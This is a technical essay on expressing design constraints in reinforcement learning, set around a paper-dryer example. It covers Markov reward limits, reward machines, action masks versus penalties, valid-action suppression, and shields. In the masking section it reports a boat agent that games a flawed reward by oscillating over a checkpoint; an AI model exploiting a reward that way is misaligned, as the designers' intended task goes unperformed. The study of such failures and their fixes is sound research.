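A Markov reward cannot express some risk-sensitive preferences. Suppose an engineer prefers a paper dryer that saves 50 units on every batch to one that saves 110 units on half the batches and nothing on the rest. The second saves more on average, 55 units. Economists usually model such a preference with a concave function of the total, such as its square root. The first dryer then scores $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.1$, and the second averages about 5.2. But Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, the total under one is a rescaled and shifted version of the total under the other.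 The square root keeps the order but is not a rescaling and shift, so no Markov reward adds up to the square root of the original total. Whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how much the agent has already earned, and a Markov reward can't depend on that amount unless the state includes it.

Modal tasks concern what the agent could do, as well as what it does. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that must always be *able* to return to its starting state, whether or not it does. A similar design constraint would be that, after each module, it must still be possible to dry the paper with the remaining positions. For one dryer, an engineer could work out which states make drying impossible and penalize them, but that list would be wrong if a module were later replaced by a stronger one. Skalse and Abate prove that every modal task has a suitable reward in any one environment,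 but that no single reward is right in all environments, except in trivial cases. They object that listing the states to penalize requires detailed knowledge of the environment, when the purpose of reinforcement learning is to act in unknown ones. This objection is weaker for the dryer, because its engineers already have a simulator.

### When does a suitable reward exist?

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries, where each lottery produces different histories with given probabilities. It shows that a Markov reward exists for a goal if and only if these preferences meet five conditions.

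1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: a designer who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
3. Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which of them the designer prefers.
4. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the designer's preferences, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
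5. Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step to the front of two histories multiplies the strength of the designer's preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if some Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, reproduces them. The first four conditions, from von Neumann and Morgenstern, guarantee that every complete history has a numerical value. An engineer could then reward the agent with the change in that value after each step, but the reward might depend on everything that happened before. The fifth condition ensures that the reward depends only on the current step.

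Completeness already excludes some goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that accepting the reward hypothesis means giving up goals whose values are incomparable or have no common measure.

The 30% limit violates independence. Always choosing $a$ is worse than always choosing $b$ because it breaks the limit. But if each option is mixed with $b$ so that it has a 20% chance of being followed, the preference reverses, because the first mixture chooses $a$ only 20% of the time and earns more than $b$ alone. The limit also violates continuity. The best policy is better than always choosing $b$, which is better than always choosing $a$, so continuity requires some mixture of the best policy and "always $a$" to be exactly as good as $b$. No such mixture exists, because the best policy is already at the limit and any chance of "always $a$" takes it over. Bowling and colleagues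 use a similar example to show that constrained Markov decision processes can violate both conditions.

An absolute ban can violate continuity too. Suppose an engineer will accept no risk of a seventh SJR module, whatever the energy saving. Any finite penalty makes some risk worth taking. With a penalty of 1,000, the agent will accept any chance of a violation below 1 in 1,000 in exchange for one extra unit of reward. This matters when chance affects the outcome. In a deterministic simulator, the agent can avoid the violation altogether, and a large enough penalty makes it do so. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method, by Sootla and colleagues, that sets the reward to minus infinity once the agent has exceeded its limit. The 2026 paper uses a bounded reward, which makes it possible to prove a limit on how far the agent's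 results can fall short.

The matching rule violates the fifth condition. The designer wants an S to follow an S and a P to follow a P, so changing the first step reverses the preference between S and P in slot 2. A factor from 0 to 1 can weaken a preference but never reverse it. Such violations are the easiest to repair, because the engineer can add the missing information to the state.

### What memory repairs

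If the state in the two-slot example also includes the module in slot 1, the reward can simply be 1 when the second module matches the first. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) offers a systematic way to add such memory. A reward machine has a finite number of internal states. It moves between them when certain events occur, and its current state determines which reward the agent receives.

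In their example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The reward machine moves to a second state when the robot picks up the coffee, and reaching the office earns a reward of 1 only after that. If the robot steps on a decoration, the episode ends with no reward. The reward for reaching the office depends on the robot's history, but it becomes a Markov reward once the robot's state includes the machine's state. Ordinary learning algorithms can then find the best policy.

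A limit of two S modules needs three machine states, for zero, one and two S modules so far. In the third state, adding another S reduces the reward by $\lambda$. A minimum number of D modules needs a similar count, with a deduction for each missing D once the last slot is filled. The rule "no S after a D" needs only two states, one for before the first D and one for after it.

The dryer's three constraints need slightly more memory. The count of SJR modules runs from 0 to 6, the count of DEP modules runs from 0 to 3 (counts above 3 need no separate state), and the previous module has one of 11 temperatures. That makes at most $7 \times 4 \times 11 = 308$ combinations, plus a starting state.

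A reward machine has a finite number of states, so it can count only up to a fixed limit. The limit doesn't matter for a row of 12 modules. For tasks that require unlimited counting, researchers have proposed machines with more memory, including counting reward automata and pushdown reward machines (*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

Some costs, such as energy or money, vary continuously, so a few machine states cannot represent them. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the exact cost so far to the state and reduces the reward when the agent exceeds its limit. The method handles limits on the expected cost, as well as two risk-sensitive limits, on the probability of exceeding a budget and on the average cost in the worst cases.

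If the state includes memory, engineers can replace the 30% limit with one that a reward can express. Suppose the factory builds machines in batches of ten, the state includes the number of scarce parts already used in the batch, and each part beyond the third incurs a penalty of 2. Each of the first three parts then adds 1 to the total reward and each further part subtracts a net 1, so the agent uses exactly three. This limit is stricter than the original because it applies to every batch instead of the long-run average. For a factory with a fixed stock of parts, it is probably also closer to what the engineers want.

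### Expressible but hard to learn

Even a reward that expresses a constraint perfectly may be useless for training. Suppose a row has 12 modules of four possible types, only one order is valid, and every other order receives the same penalty. An agent that picks types at random finds the valid order about once in $4^{12}$ attempts, or about 17 million. The dryer's ten million training steps are about 830,000 full rows, so an untrained agent would have about a 5% chance of finding it. A penalty for each misplaced module has the same best design, but it also separates nearly valid rows from worse ones, so the agent can learn from invalid rows.

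Toro Icarte and colleagues use the structure of reward machines to speed up learning. After each action, their program calculates what the reward and next machine state would have been from every possible machine state, and the agent learns from all of these cases. In the design example, the agent would learn from placing one S module in slot 3 what happens there after zero, one or two earlier S modules. Another of their methods rewards the agent for progress through the machine without changing the best policy.

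Szepesvári's post proves that, even with a complete model and no learning, it is NP-hard to check whether any deterministic policy meets the limits of a constrained Markov decision process, so there is probably no algorithm that is fast in every case. The proof takes a known hard problem, finding a route that visits every point of a network exactly once and returns to the start, and expresses it as two limits on a single reward. The check is usually much easier if the policy may choose at random.

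### How much does this matter for designs?

The table sorts the constraints discussed so far by what a reward penalty would need to express them.

| Constraint | What the penalty needs |
|---|---|
| The paper must be dry at the end of the row | Nothing more, since the state includes the moisture |
| At most six SJR modules | The number of SJR modules so far |
| At least three DEP modules | The number of DEP modules so far |
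| DEP and SP modules keep the previous temperature | The previous module's temperature |
| At most 30% of machines use a part, on average | A changing multiplier, or a count if the limit applies to each batch |
| No risk of violation at any price, where chance affects the outcome | An infinite penalty |

Only the last two are inexpressible in principle with a fixed, finite penalty. It is therefore largely true that the formal results rarely matter for design, where most constraints need only a larger state or better training. A row of 12 modules has a finite number of possible histories, so if the state recorded the whole row, a penalty could express any rule about the finished design. This supports Chen and colleagues' view that penalties are flexible about the type of constraint.

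The state they actually used lacks information needed for their three constraints, because it omits the modules already placed. An agent trained with penalties in that set-up might still memorize one valid row, since the state includes the position, but it could not reliably determine whether the next SJR module would be its sixth or seventh. The engineer can add the missing counts, but must do so before training starts because they are part of the network's input. A constraint added later may therefore require a new network as well as a new reward.

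## How does an action mask change what the agent learns?

A penalty has an effect only after the agent has tried a forbidden action and lost reward for it. A mask applied during training prevents the attempt. This usually speeds up learning, sometimes greatly, but the network learns nothing about the masked actions.

### The gradient with and without a mask

Huang and Ontañón work through a small example in which an agent chooses once among four actions, $a_0$ to $a_3$, and receives a reward of 1 whichever it picks. All four logits equal 1, so each action has a probability of 0.25. Suppose the agent picks $a_0$.

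Policy gradient methods such as PPO now adjust the network to make $a_0$ more probable, in proportion to the reward that followed. The adjustment follows the gradient of $\log \pi(a_0)$, which measures how strongly each logit affects the probability of the chosen action. With softmax, the gradient is $1-\pi(a_0)$ for the logit of the chosen action and $-\pi(a)$ for the logit of every other action $a$. The table gives the result without a mask and with a mask on $a_2$.

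| | $a_0$ (chosen) | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without a mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient without a mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability with $a_2$ masked | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gradient with $a_2$ masked | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The mask replaces the network's logit for $a_2$ with a constant, so changing that logit doesn't change the action probabilities. Its gradient is therefore zero.

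With a step size of 1, the update turns the four logits into about 1.67, 0.67, 1 and 0.67. The forbidden action, $a_2$, now has a higher logit than two of the allowed ones. If an engineer lifted the mask now, the agent would pick $a_2$ 23% of the time and $a_1$ 16% of the time, although it has never tried $a_2$. In a real network the logits share most of their weights, so updates to the other logits also change the masked action's logit. That change doesn't depend on how good the masked action is in that state, which is one reason why agents can choose badly when engineers remove a mask after training.

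Huang and Ontañón prove that training with a mask is mathematically sound. The theorem behind policy gradient methods requires the action probabilities to be differentiable functions of the network's weights. The mask comes from an outside program that returns only 0 or 1, but it meets this requirement because, in any given state, it either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The last row of the table is therefore the true gradient of the masked policy, so training improves the policy that actually chooses the agent's actions.

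In principle, a penalty can lead to the same policy as a mask. *VAM* (2026), which uses chess as its test case, ends the episode with a fixed penalty whenever the agent picks an action outside the mask. It notes that as the penalty grows to infinity, the optimal policy gives such actions zero probability, exactly as a hard mask does. However, very large penalties can keep an agent from finding that optimal policy.

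### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón compared the two methods by training PPO agents to play μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent has a base and a worker, and earns 1 point when the worker harvests a resource and another when the worker brings it back to the base. A game lasts at most 200 steps. At each step the agent picks a square of the map and then an order for the unit there. A square is valid only if it contains one of the agent's own units. There are usually two valid squares on a map of any size, so the share of invalid choices is higher on larger maps. On the largest map, an agent that picks squares at random selects one of its own units less than once per game on average.

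The table shows the average return at the end of training, over four runs with different random seeds.

| Map | Chance that a random square is valid | No penalty | Penalty 0.01 | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 1 | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 12.5% | 30.25 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| 10×10 | 2% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 16×16 | 0.8% | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 40 |
| 24×24 | 0.3% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 40 |

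The masked agents reached 40 on every map. The penalized agents matched them only on the smallest map with the smallest penalty, where they took 14% of the training time to reach 40, compared with 9% for the masked agents. On the larger maps, the penalized agents never exceeded 1.

The penalties did enforce the constraint, though. On the 24×24 map, the agent without a penalty picked an invalid square about 198 times per game, and a penalty of 0.01 or 0.1 reduced this to zero. But these agents had also stopped harvesting, much like the heavily penalized agent in the four-slot example that drifts towards PPPP. A penalty of 1 did worst, and Huang and Ontañón attribute this to the penalty discouraging exploration.

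The masked agents received their first reward much sooner than the unmasked agents. They took 0.05% to 0.08% of training, or 250 to 400 steps, while the unmasked agents took between 0.4% and 3.4%. The paper is inconsistent about which penalty produced the slowest result, 3.43% on the 10×10 map. It is listed under a penalty of 0.01 in the text but under a penalty of 1 in the results table, where the figure for 0.01 is 1.57%.

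The mask in this experiment covered only the choice of unit and the choice of a target to attack, so a masked agent could still order a worker to move in an impossible direction. The results therefore show that masking the largest source of invalid actions can be enough. However, they come from one easy task and 500,000 training steps, and some of the penalized agents might have caught up with more training.

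Huang and Ontañón also tested an easy programming mistake they call naive masking, in which the program applies the mask when the agent chooses an action but not when it calculates the gradient. In the four-action example, the agent would choose among three actions with probability 0.33 each, but the update would use the second row of the table, including the −0.25 for $a_2$, so it would no longer follow the gradient of the policy that acts. The agents still did well, with returns of 60 on the smallest map (where they learned to fetch extra resources from the far side), 40 on the next two and 38.5 on the largest. But training on the largest map took 49% of the available time, compared with 18% for the correct version. The policy also changed far more between updates, which PPO is designed to prevent, and Huang and Ontañón expect this to cause trouble on harder tasks.

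### Why agents without a mask stop choosing valid actions

The mask's advantage comes partly from preventing wasted attempts at invalid actions. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* identifies another cause, which comes from how neural networks generalize.

Suppose the agent in the four-action example has no mask, picks the forbidden action $a_2$ and loses 1 unit of reward. The negative reward reverses the gradient, so the update lowers the logit of $a_2$ by 0.75 and raises the others by 0.25. The probability of $a_2$ falls from 0.25 to 0.11, as the engineer intended. But $a_2$ may be allowed, and even necessary, in another state the agent has not yet reached. If the network does not yet distinguish the two states, the probability of $a_2$ falls to 0.11 there too.

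In the paper's example, a corridor leads to a staircase, and the action "descend" is useful only at the staircase. While the agent learns to walk down the corridor, many updates make "descend" less probable, so by the time it reaches the staircase, it has almost no chance of choosing that action.

To calculate the size of this effect, the paper treats the logit of action $a$ in state $s$ as $\phi(s)^\top w_a$. Here $\phi(s)$ is the list of features that the earlier layers of the network compute for the state, and $w_a$ holds the weights for the action. An update in a visited state $s$ moves $w_a$ along $\phi(s)$, which also changes the logit in an unvisited state $s^*$ wherever the features of the two states overlap. Let $K_T$ be the total amount by which the logit of $a$ in $s^*$ has fallen after $T$ updates. If there are $n$ actions and all of them start out equally probable, then

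$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}.$$

With 43 actions, an action's probability starts at about 0.023, and a total fall of 5.5 in its logit brings that probability below 1 in 10,000. The proof assumes that the features stay fixed, that the action is invalid in every state visited so far, and that an invalid action is always worse than the best valid one.

Many algorithms give the agent a bonus for acting randomly, which sets a lower limit on the probability, but the guaranteed limit is tiny. The paper's formula for it is $e^{-r_{\max}/(\beta(1-\gamma))}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\beta$ is the size of the bonus. With $\beta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the settings for two of the paper's three networks, and a largest reward of 1, the limit is $e^{-10{,}000}$. The bonus may keep the probability higher than this in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee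 it.

The main experiments use Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, of which only five to eight are valid in a typical state. Without a mask, the agent's probability of choosing "descend" in states where it was valid dropped below 1 in 10,000 within 50 million training steps and stayed below 1 in 100 for more than 100 million steps. With a mask, it stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

Most of the unmasked agents eventually recovered. After a billion steps, their returns in Craftax were only 4% to 12% below those of the masked agents. In a simpler version of the game, the two groups had about equal returns, and in a third task, a series of rooms connected by doors, both came close to the maximum. So suppression slows training more than it lowers final performance, at least when training is long enough for the agent to reach by chance the rare states where the suppressed action is valid.

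In Craftax, an invalid action does nothing and earns nothing, so these experiments compare a mask with no mask, rather than with a penalty. In the theory, an invalid action's logit falls faster the further its result is below the agent's average, so a penalty should make suppression worse. This may partly explain what happened in μRTS, where the agent can't select a given square until the worker is standing on it, so almost every square is invalid almost all the time.

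### Learning the mask

A mask needs a program that can determine which actions are valid. Engineers sometimes have such a program in the simulator but not where they use the policy, so the network has to learn to predict validity itself. The paper on suppression therefore adds a feasibility classifier to the network, with one extra output per action that estimates the probability that the action is valid in the current state. During training, the true mask still restricts the agent's choices, while the extra outputs learn to reproduce it. Training gives more weight to errors that would change what the policy does, so a mistake about an action the agent would never choose has little effect. When the policy is used without the true mask, the agent can choose only actions whose estimated probability of being valid is above 0.5.

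The table gives the returns in Craftax for three types of network.

| Network | No mask | True mask | True mask, trained with classifier | Predicted mask, trained with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 26.9 | 30.4 | 28.7 | 28.6 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.3 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| Transformer hybrid | 43.9 | 45.6 | 48.8 | 43.2 |

With the predicted mask, the agents do about as well as agents trained without a mask, or slightly better. The paper reports that using the predicted mask lowers return by 2%, but this compares the hybrid's 43.2 with the unmasked agent's 43.9. The hybrid's return is 11% lower with the predicted mask than with the true mask. The weighting of errors matters a great deal, since the hybrid's return under the predicted mask was only 21.2 with a standard classification loss.

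The classifier also changes how the network represents states. The correlation between the features of states where an action is valid and those where it is invalid was about 0.8 with a mask alone and about 0.4 with the classifier. Overlap between these features causes suppression, so a classifier should also help agents that train without a mask. An unmasked agent with a classifier still suppressed "descend" at first, but it recovered sharply after 125 to 150 million steps and had caught up with the masked agents by 400 million.

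The classifier judges individual actions correctly 99% of the time. That is good enough for a game, but a design constraint must hold in every design. If errors were independent, a predicted mask for 43 actions would contain at least one error in about a third of states. Some of these errors would forbid a valid action, which doesn't violate the constraint, but others would allow an invalid one.

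*Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) describes a method that needs less information during training. One of its tasks is Sudoku with the board given as an image. The programmer writes down the rules, for example that a 1 may not go into a row that already contains a 1, but supplies no way of reading the board. The network learns to estimate where the numbers are, using a probability model that rules out impossible boards from the start. The program then takes the most probable board, checks each move against the rules and masks the moves that break them. The network learns to read the board from a single label per move, which records whether the move led to a violation. Across four tasks, Han and colleagues report that their method learned faster than all the methods they compared it with, and with far fewer violations during training.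 The mask can still be wrong if the network misreads the board, even though the rules are exact.

Reboul and colleagues consider the case in which nobody knows the mask in advance and every check takes substantial resources. They argue that penalties are a poor way to learn the mask because they mix information about validity with information about reward. Rewards are often noisy, so an agent has to average them over many attempts. A single attempt is enough to establish permanently whether an action is valid, but the agent loses this certainty when the penalty is added to the reward.

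Their own algorithms treat the two separately. They assume that each attempt reveals an exact score, which is positive for valid actions, and that the score is a weighted sum of $d$ known features with unknown weights. An agent that avoids every mistake it can predict from earlier attempts then makes at most $d$ mistakes. Suppose a dryer has an unknown weight limit, the weights of the four module types are also unknown, and each attempt reveals how far the row is from the limit. There are five unknown numbers, so the agent exceeds the limit at most five times before it can predict every case. Few real constraints are this simple. Whether a row dries the paper, for instance, depends on the modules in a more complicated way.

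### Penalizing probabilities instead of rewards

Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026), in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, propose a penalty that avoids some of the weaknesses of a deduction from the reward. Their agent schedules jobs in a factory where each job must visit certain machines in a fixed order, new jobs arrive at random and machines break down. Instead of changing the reward, they add a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes:

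$$L_{\text{inv}} = \lambda \sum_{a \text{ invalid in } s} \pi(a \mid s).$$

The loss term is the total probability that the policy gives to invalid actions, multiplied by a weight. It acts on all the invalid actions in every state the agent visits, so the agent doesn't have to waste steps picking them. A reward penalty teaches the agent about an invalid action only when the agent picks it.

Like other penalties, though, this term never reduces the probability of an invalid action to exactly zero. If one action is invalid and has probability $\pi$, the term pushes its logit down with a strength of $\lambda\pi(1-\pi)$. In the four-action example, that strength is about $0.19\lambda$ at first, but only $0.01\lambda$ once the probability has fallen to 1%. The push also passes through the shared weights, so it could suppress valid actions in other states, as a deduction from the reward can.

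Lassoued and colleagues use the two methods for different constraints. They want the network to learn the order of operations in a job, since that rule is permanent, and so rely less on an outside program. They handle breakdowns with an ordinary mask because these are temporary and the agent gains nothing from learning them. The same division is sensible in design, where some rules follow from physics and others depend on which parts are currently in stock.

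Lassoued and colleagues report no separate results for the loss term, so their experiments don't show how well it works. They compared an agent using an ordinary mask with one that could pick any action but had each invalid choice replaced by a random valid one. On a problem with 15 jobs and 15 machines, the masked agent improved steadily over five million steps, while the other fluctuated and ended with a lower reward. They left reward penalties out of this comparison, partly because the deductions would have lowered the measured reward and made the mask look better than it was.

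### How much does the choice matter?

Most published comparisons favor masks. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* cites a 2023 study by Hou and colleagues in which masks beat penalties by more than 50%. Stappert and colleagues, whose agent stores and retrieves items in lanes, point out that masking impossible moves, such as storing in a full lane, removes the need to penalize them. They expect this to shorten training episodes. But masks are not always better. A small penalty did as well as a mask on the smallest μRTS map, unmasked agents did about as well as masked ones in the simpler version of Craftax, and masking hurt learning in a study of computer-aided design.

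Some comparisons also give the masked agent more information than the penalized one. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) enforces budgets by allowing the agent only to do nothing once a budget runs out. Every method that used this rule had zero budget violations, but the paper does not credit the methods for this because the environment enforces the rule. Agents under this rule also observe their remaining budget, while the agent trained with the penalty does not. An agent that can't observe its budget would have trouble staying within it under any penalty, so a difference between the two methods may not come from the mask itself.

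Chen and colleagues rely on Huang and Ontañón to argue that penalties work badly when most actions are invalid. That evidence is weaker for the dryer than it looks. After the first module, the temperature rule forbids 20 of the 44 options, because DEP and SP modules must each keep one particular temperature out of 11. Once the row contains six SJR modules, the limit on SJR modules forbids another 11. That still leaves 13 valid options, or 30%. On the smallest μRTS map, only 12.5% were valid, and a penalty of 0.01 was enough.

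Suppression is probably the greater danger for the dryer. A DEP module is valid only at the same temperature as the previous module, so an agent that chooses temperatures at random breaks the rule with ten out of every eleven DEP modules it places after the first position. A penalty would therefore lower the probability of DEP modules in general, even though the design needs at least three of them and the policy already tends to avoid them. Because the dryer's state omits the previous module's temperature, the network would have no reliable way to learn when a DEP module is allowed. A mask applied during training would leave the one valid DEP option open at every position, and violations at the other ten temperatures would not lower that option's logit.

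## Which constraints can an action mask express?

At every step, a mask divides the available actions into allowed and forbidden ones. It can enforce a rule about the finished design only if its program can compute which of those actions would break the rule. The program can check some rules from the current state alone, but others require a record of the past, a model of the future or a running budget of risk.

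### Rules about the current state

A mask that uses only the current state can forbid particular actions in particular situations. The dryer's state includes the position in the row, so a mask can require a solid plate in position 1 by forbidding the other three module types there. The state also includes the paper's moisture, so a mask could forbid air above 150 °C once the paper is nearly dry. Many masks in video games work this way. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of removing attack actions when no opponent is within reach.

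### Rules about the past

Whether an action breaks a cap or an ordering depends on the modules the agent has already placed. The dryer's state omits these, but a mask is an ordinary program and can keep its own record of them. This is an advantage over penalties, because the mask can enforce a limit using a count that the network never receives. Without that count, the network can't plan for the limit, so the designs may be worse, but they will still be valid.

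In *Pure-Past Action Masking*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues write such rules as logical formulas about the history. Each action has its own formula, and the mask allows the action only while that formula is true. Besides "and", "or" and "not", the formulas use two operators. "Yesterday A" means that A was true one step earlier. "A since B" means that B was true at some step and that A has been true at every step after it. The abbreviation "once A" means that A was true at the current step or an earlier one.

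In this language, the limit of two S modules in the four-slot example becomes a condition for placing an S:

$$\text{not once}\,(S \text{ and yesterday once } S).$$

The part in brackets is true when the agent places an S and has already placed one. Suppose the agent builds S, P, S.

| Slot just filled | Module | once S | once (S and yesterday once S) | May S come next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | true | false | yes |
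| 2 | P | true | false | yes |
| 3 | S | true | true | no |

The program can evaluate the formula at each step without rereading the history, because it only needs the previous truth value of each part. For example, "once A" is true now if A is true now or if "once A" was true one step ago. The memory needed therefore grows with the length of the formula, not the length of the history. An ordering such as "no S after a D" is even simpler, since the mask allows an S while "once D" is false. For a limit of six, most programmers would use a counter, but the formal language makes it possible to prove general results about masks.

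Varricchione and colleagues prove that if the agent's state includes the truth values the mask uses, the best policy under the mask is also the best of all policies that obey the rules. The mask therefore lowers the reward the agent can achieve only as much as the rules themselves do.

In one experiment, a simulated robot serves drinks and snacks to four party guests. It may not serve alcohol to children or give anyone a second drink or snack, but it can't tell children from adults and doesn't remember whom it has served. The mask uses both pieces of information to determine when the robot may serve. For comparison, a second robot, trained with extra rewards for following the rules, broke them a median of 164.5 times and took longer to learn to serve everyone.

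In their other experiment, the mask makes up for a badly chosen reward. A boat should sail clockwise around a small track with a checkpoint on each side. It loses 1 point for every move and earns 3 for entering a checkpoint in the clockwise direction, so it can collect points by moving back and forth over a single checkpoint. The unmasked agent learned to do this and made as many anticlockwise moves as clockwise ones. The mask allows a move west only if the last checkpoint was the eastern or southern one, and it has similar rules for the other three directions. The agent learned to sail full laps with this mask.

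### Minimum numbers and dead ends

A mask whose formula refers only to the present and past can still require its designer to calculate what will happen next. Varricchione and colleagues also give the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank, taken from earlier work on safe reinforcement learning. The agent opens or closes the inlet valve. The water level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Their mask allows "open" only if the level is at most 93 litres, because the tank gains at most 2 litres per second and three seconds of filling from 93 litres can bring it to no more than 99.

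If its rules are taken literally, the mask can still forbid every action. The limit of 93 applies at every second, even when the valve is already open. If the valve opens at 93 litres and the level reaches 95 a second later, the mask forbids "open" because the level is above 93, and it forbids "close" because the valve has been open for only one second. Varricchione and colleagues assume that at least one action is always allowed, so their proofs don't cover this situation. To guarantee that an action is always available, a mask must also forbid any action that leads to a dead end, and a mask that does this is called a lookahead mask.

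A mask can also use lookahead to enforce a minimum. Suppose a design needs at least a certain number of D modules. Let $m$ be the number of D modules still missing and $k$ the number of empty slots. The mask allows every module type while $k > m$ and only D modules once $k = m$.

This rule can't fail if the design starts with at least as many slots as required modules. Each placement lowers $k$ by one. If $k$ was greater than $m$, it is still at least $m$ afterwards. If $k$ was equal to $m$, the agent had to place a D, which lowers $m$ by one as well. So $m$ never exceeds $k$, and when no slots are left, no D modules are missing. If several types have minimums, the mask adds up the missing modules across them and allows only types that are still missing once the total equals $k$.

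For a full row of 12 modules, this rule guarantees the dryer's three DEP modules. It is compatible with the other two constraints, because the SJR limit never forbids a DEP module and the temperature rule always allows at least one temperature for it. For rows of fixed length, a few lines of code can therefore provide the guarantee that Chen and colleagues consider difficult. Their objection about placement still applies, because if engineers add the mask to a finished policy that avoids DEP modules, it pushes those modules to the end of the row.

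The dryer's rows vary in length, however, because an episode ends as soon as the paper is dry. When Chen and colleagues applied only the temperature rule, their search produced rows of 8 to 12 modules for 11 belt speeds, and only two of these rows used all 12 positions. If a row contains no DEP modules, the counting rule has no effect until position 10, so a row that dries the paper in eight modules can end without any DEP modules.

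The mask could use the simulator to check each option and forbid those that would dry the paper too early, but this can leave the agent with no allowed action. For example, if the paper is almost dry and two DEP modules are still missing, any further module might end the episode. DEP modules also dry slowly, so if the mask forces three of them into the last positions, the paper may come out wet. To avoid both problems, the mask must check whether some sequence of further modules includes the missing DEP modules and finishes drying the paper by position 12.

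### How hard is perfect lookahead?

In principle, a program could check this by trying every way of finishing the row. It would allow an action only if at least one valid design begins with the modules placed so far, followed by that action. If the simulator is deterministic and a valid design exists, such a mask enforces any constraint on the finished design without excluding any valid design. For these constraints, masks are limited only by how much computation is practical.

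With five positions left, a row of 12 can be finished in $44^5$, or about 165 million, ways. Chen and colleagues' simulator takes about 40 seconds to simulate four minutes of drying, or a little over 3 seconds per module. A single processor thread would need about 17 years to try every possibility, and the mask must be computed before every choice.

A cleverer program can often do much better, but not always. A program that can tell whether any partial design can still become a valid one can also solve the whole constraint problem. It first checks the empty design, which shows whether a valid design exists, and then adds one module at a time, always picking one that keeps a valid design possible. Checking partial designs is therefore at least as hard as finding a valid design. In Sudoku, for example, a mask can easily forbid a digit that already appears in the same row, but an agent that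 follows this rule can still reach a board that has no solution. Deciding whether a partly filled board has a solution is NP-hard for boards of arbitrary size.

Rules that need little memory are much easier to express in a mask. Leaving aside whether the paper dries, a program checking the dryer's three constraints needs to track at most 308 combinations of counts and temperature, plus a starting state. A full row has 12 positions, so the program examines fewer than 4,000 cases. It can start with the last position, mark the cases that end in a valid row, and work backwards. The drying requirement makes the problem hard because moisture and temperature vary continuously and every module changes them.

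When exact lookahead takes too long, the engineer can use an approximation. A cautious mask allows an action only if the program has found a way to complete a valid design after it. This guarantees a valid design but may exclude the best one. A permissive mask forbids an action only if the program has proved that no valid design can follow. This keeps the best design available, but the agent may reach a dead end.

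### Shields

A shield is a lookahead mask that a program calculates from a model of the environment and a formal description of what must not happen, so the engineer doesn't have to work out numbers like the 93 litres by hand. Varricchione and colleagues prove that, given the same information, their masks can be as restrictive in every situation as any shield built from the usual kind of safety formula. But someone must write a condition for each action in their masks, while a shield's program derives the conditions itself. The computation this takes can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

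In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) describe software that calculates shields for environments that involve chance. The procedure has four steps.

1. The engineer writes a model that contains only the features relevant to safety, marks the unsafe states, and chooses the largest acceptable risk, $\delta$.
2. For each state $s$, the program calculates $\beta(s)$, the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on.
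3. For each action, it averages $\beta$ over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$:
$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\beta(s').$$
4. The mask allows the actions whose risk is at most $\delta$. If there are none, it allows the least risky ones.

Suppose an action leads with probability 0.1 to a state where even the safest behavior fails with probability 0.3, and otherwise to a state with no risk. Its risk is $0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.03$, so a shield with $\delta = 0.05$ allows it and a shield with $\delta = 0.01$ forbids it. If the environment is deterministic, every risk is 0 or 1, and the shield with $\delta = 0$ is the perfect lookahead mask.

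The standard way to calculate $\beta$ is to start with 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others, then repeatedly replace each safe state's value with the risk of its safest action. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that these values approach the true ones from below, so stopping early underestimates the risk. They instead use algorithms that calculate an upper bound on the risk, which keeps the guarantee.

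Pranger and Könighofer tested their shields in small grid worlds. In one, the agent must cross slippery tiles to reach a goal without sliding into lava. With $\delta$ at 1% or 0.1%, shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. Unshielded agents eventually earned reasonable rewards too, but they fell in throughout training. The software lists every state of the model separately, which restricts it to small problems. To shield the dryer, an engineer would have to divide moisture and temperature into coarse steps, and the guarantee would hold only if the coarse model never underestimated the risk.

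### Shields with an incomplete model

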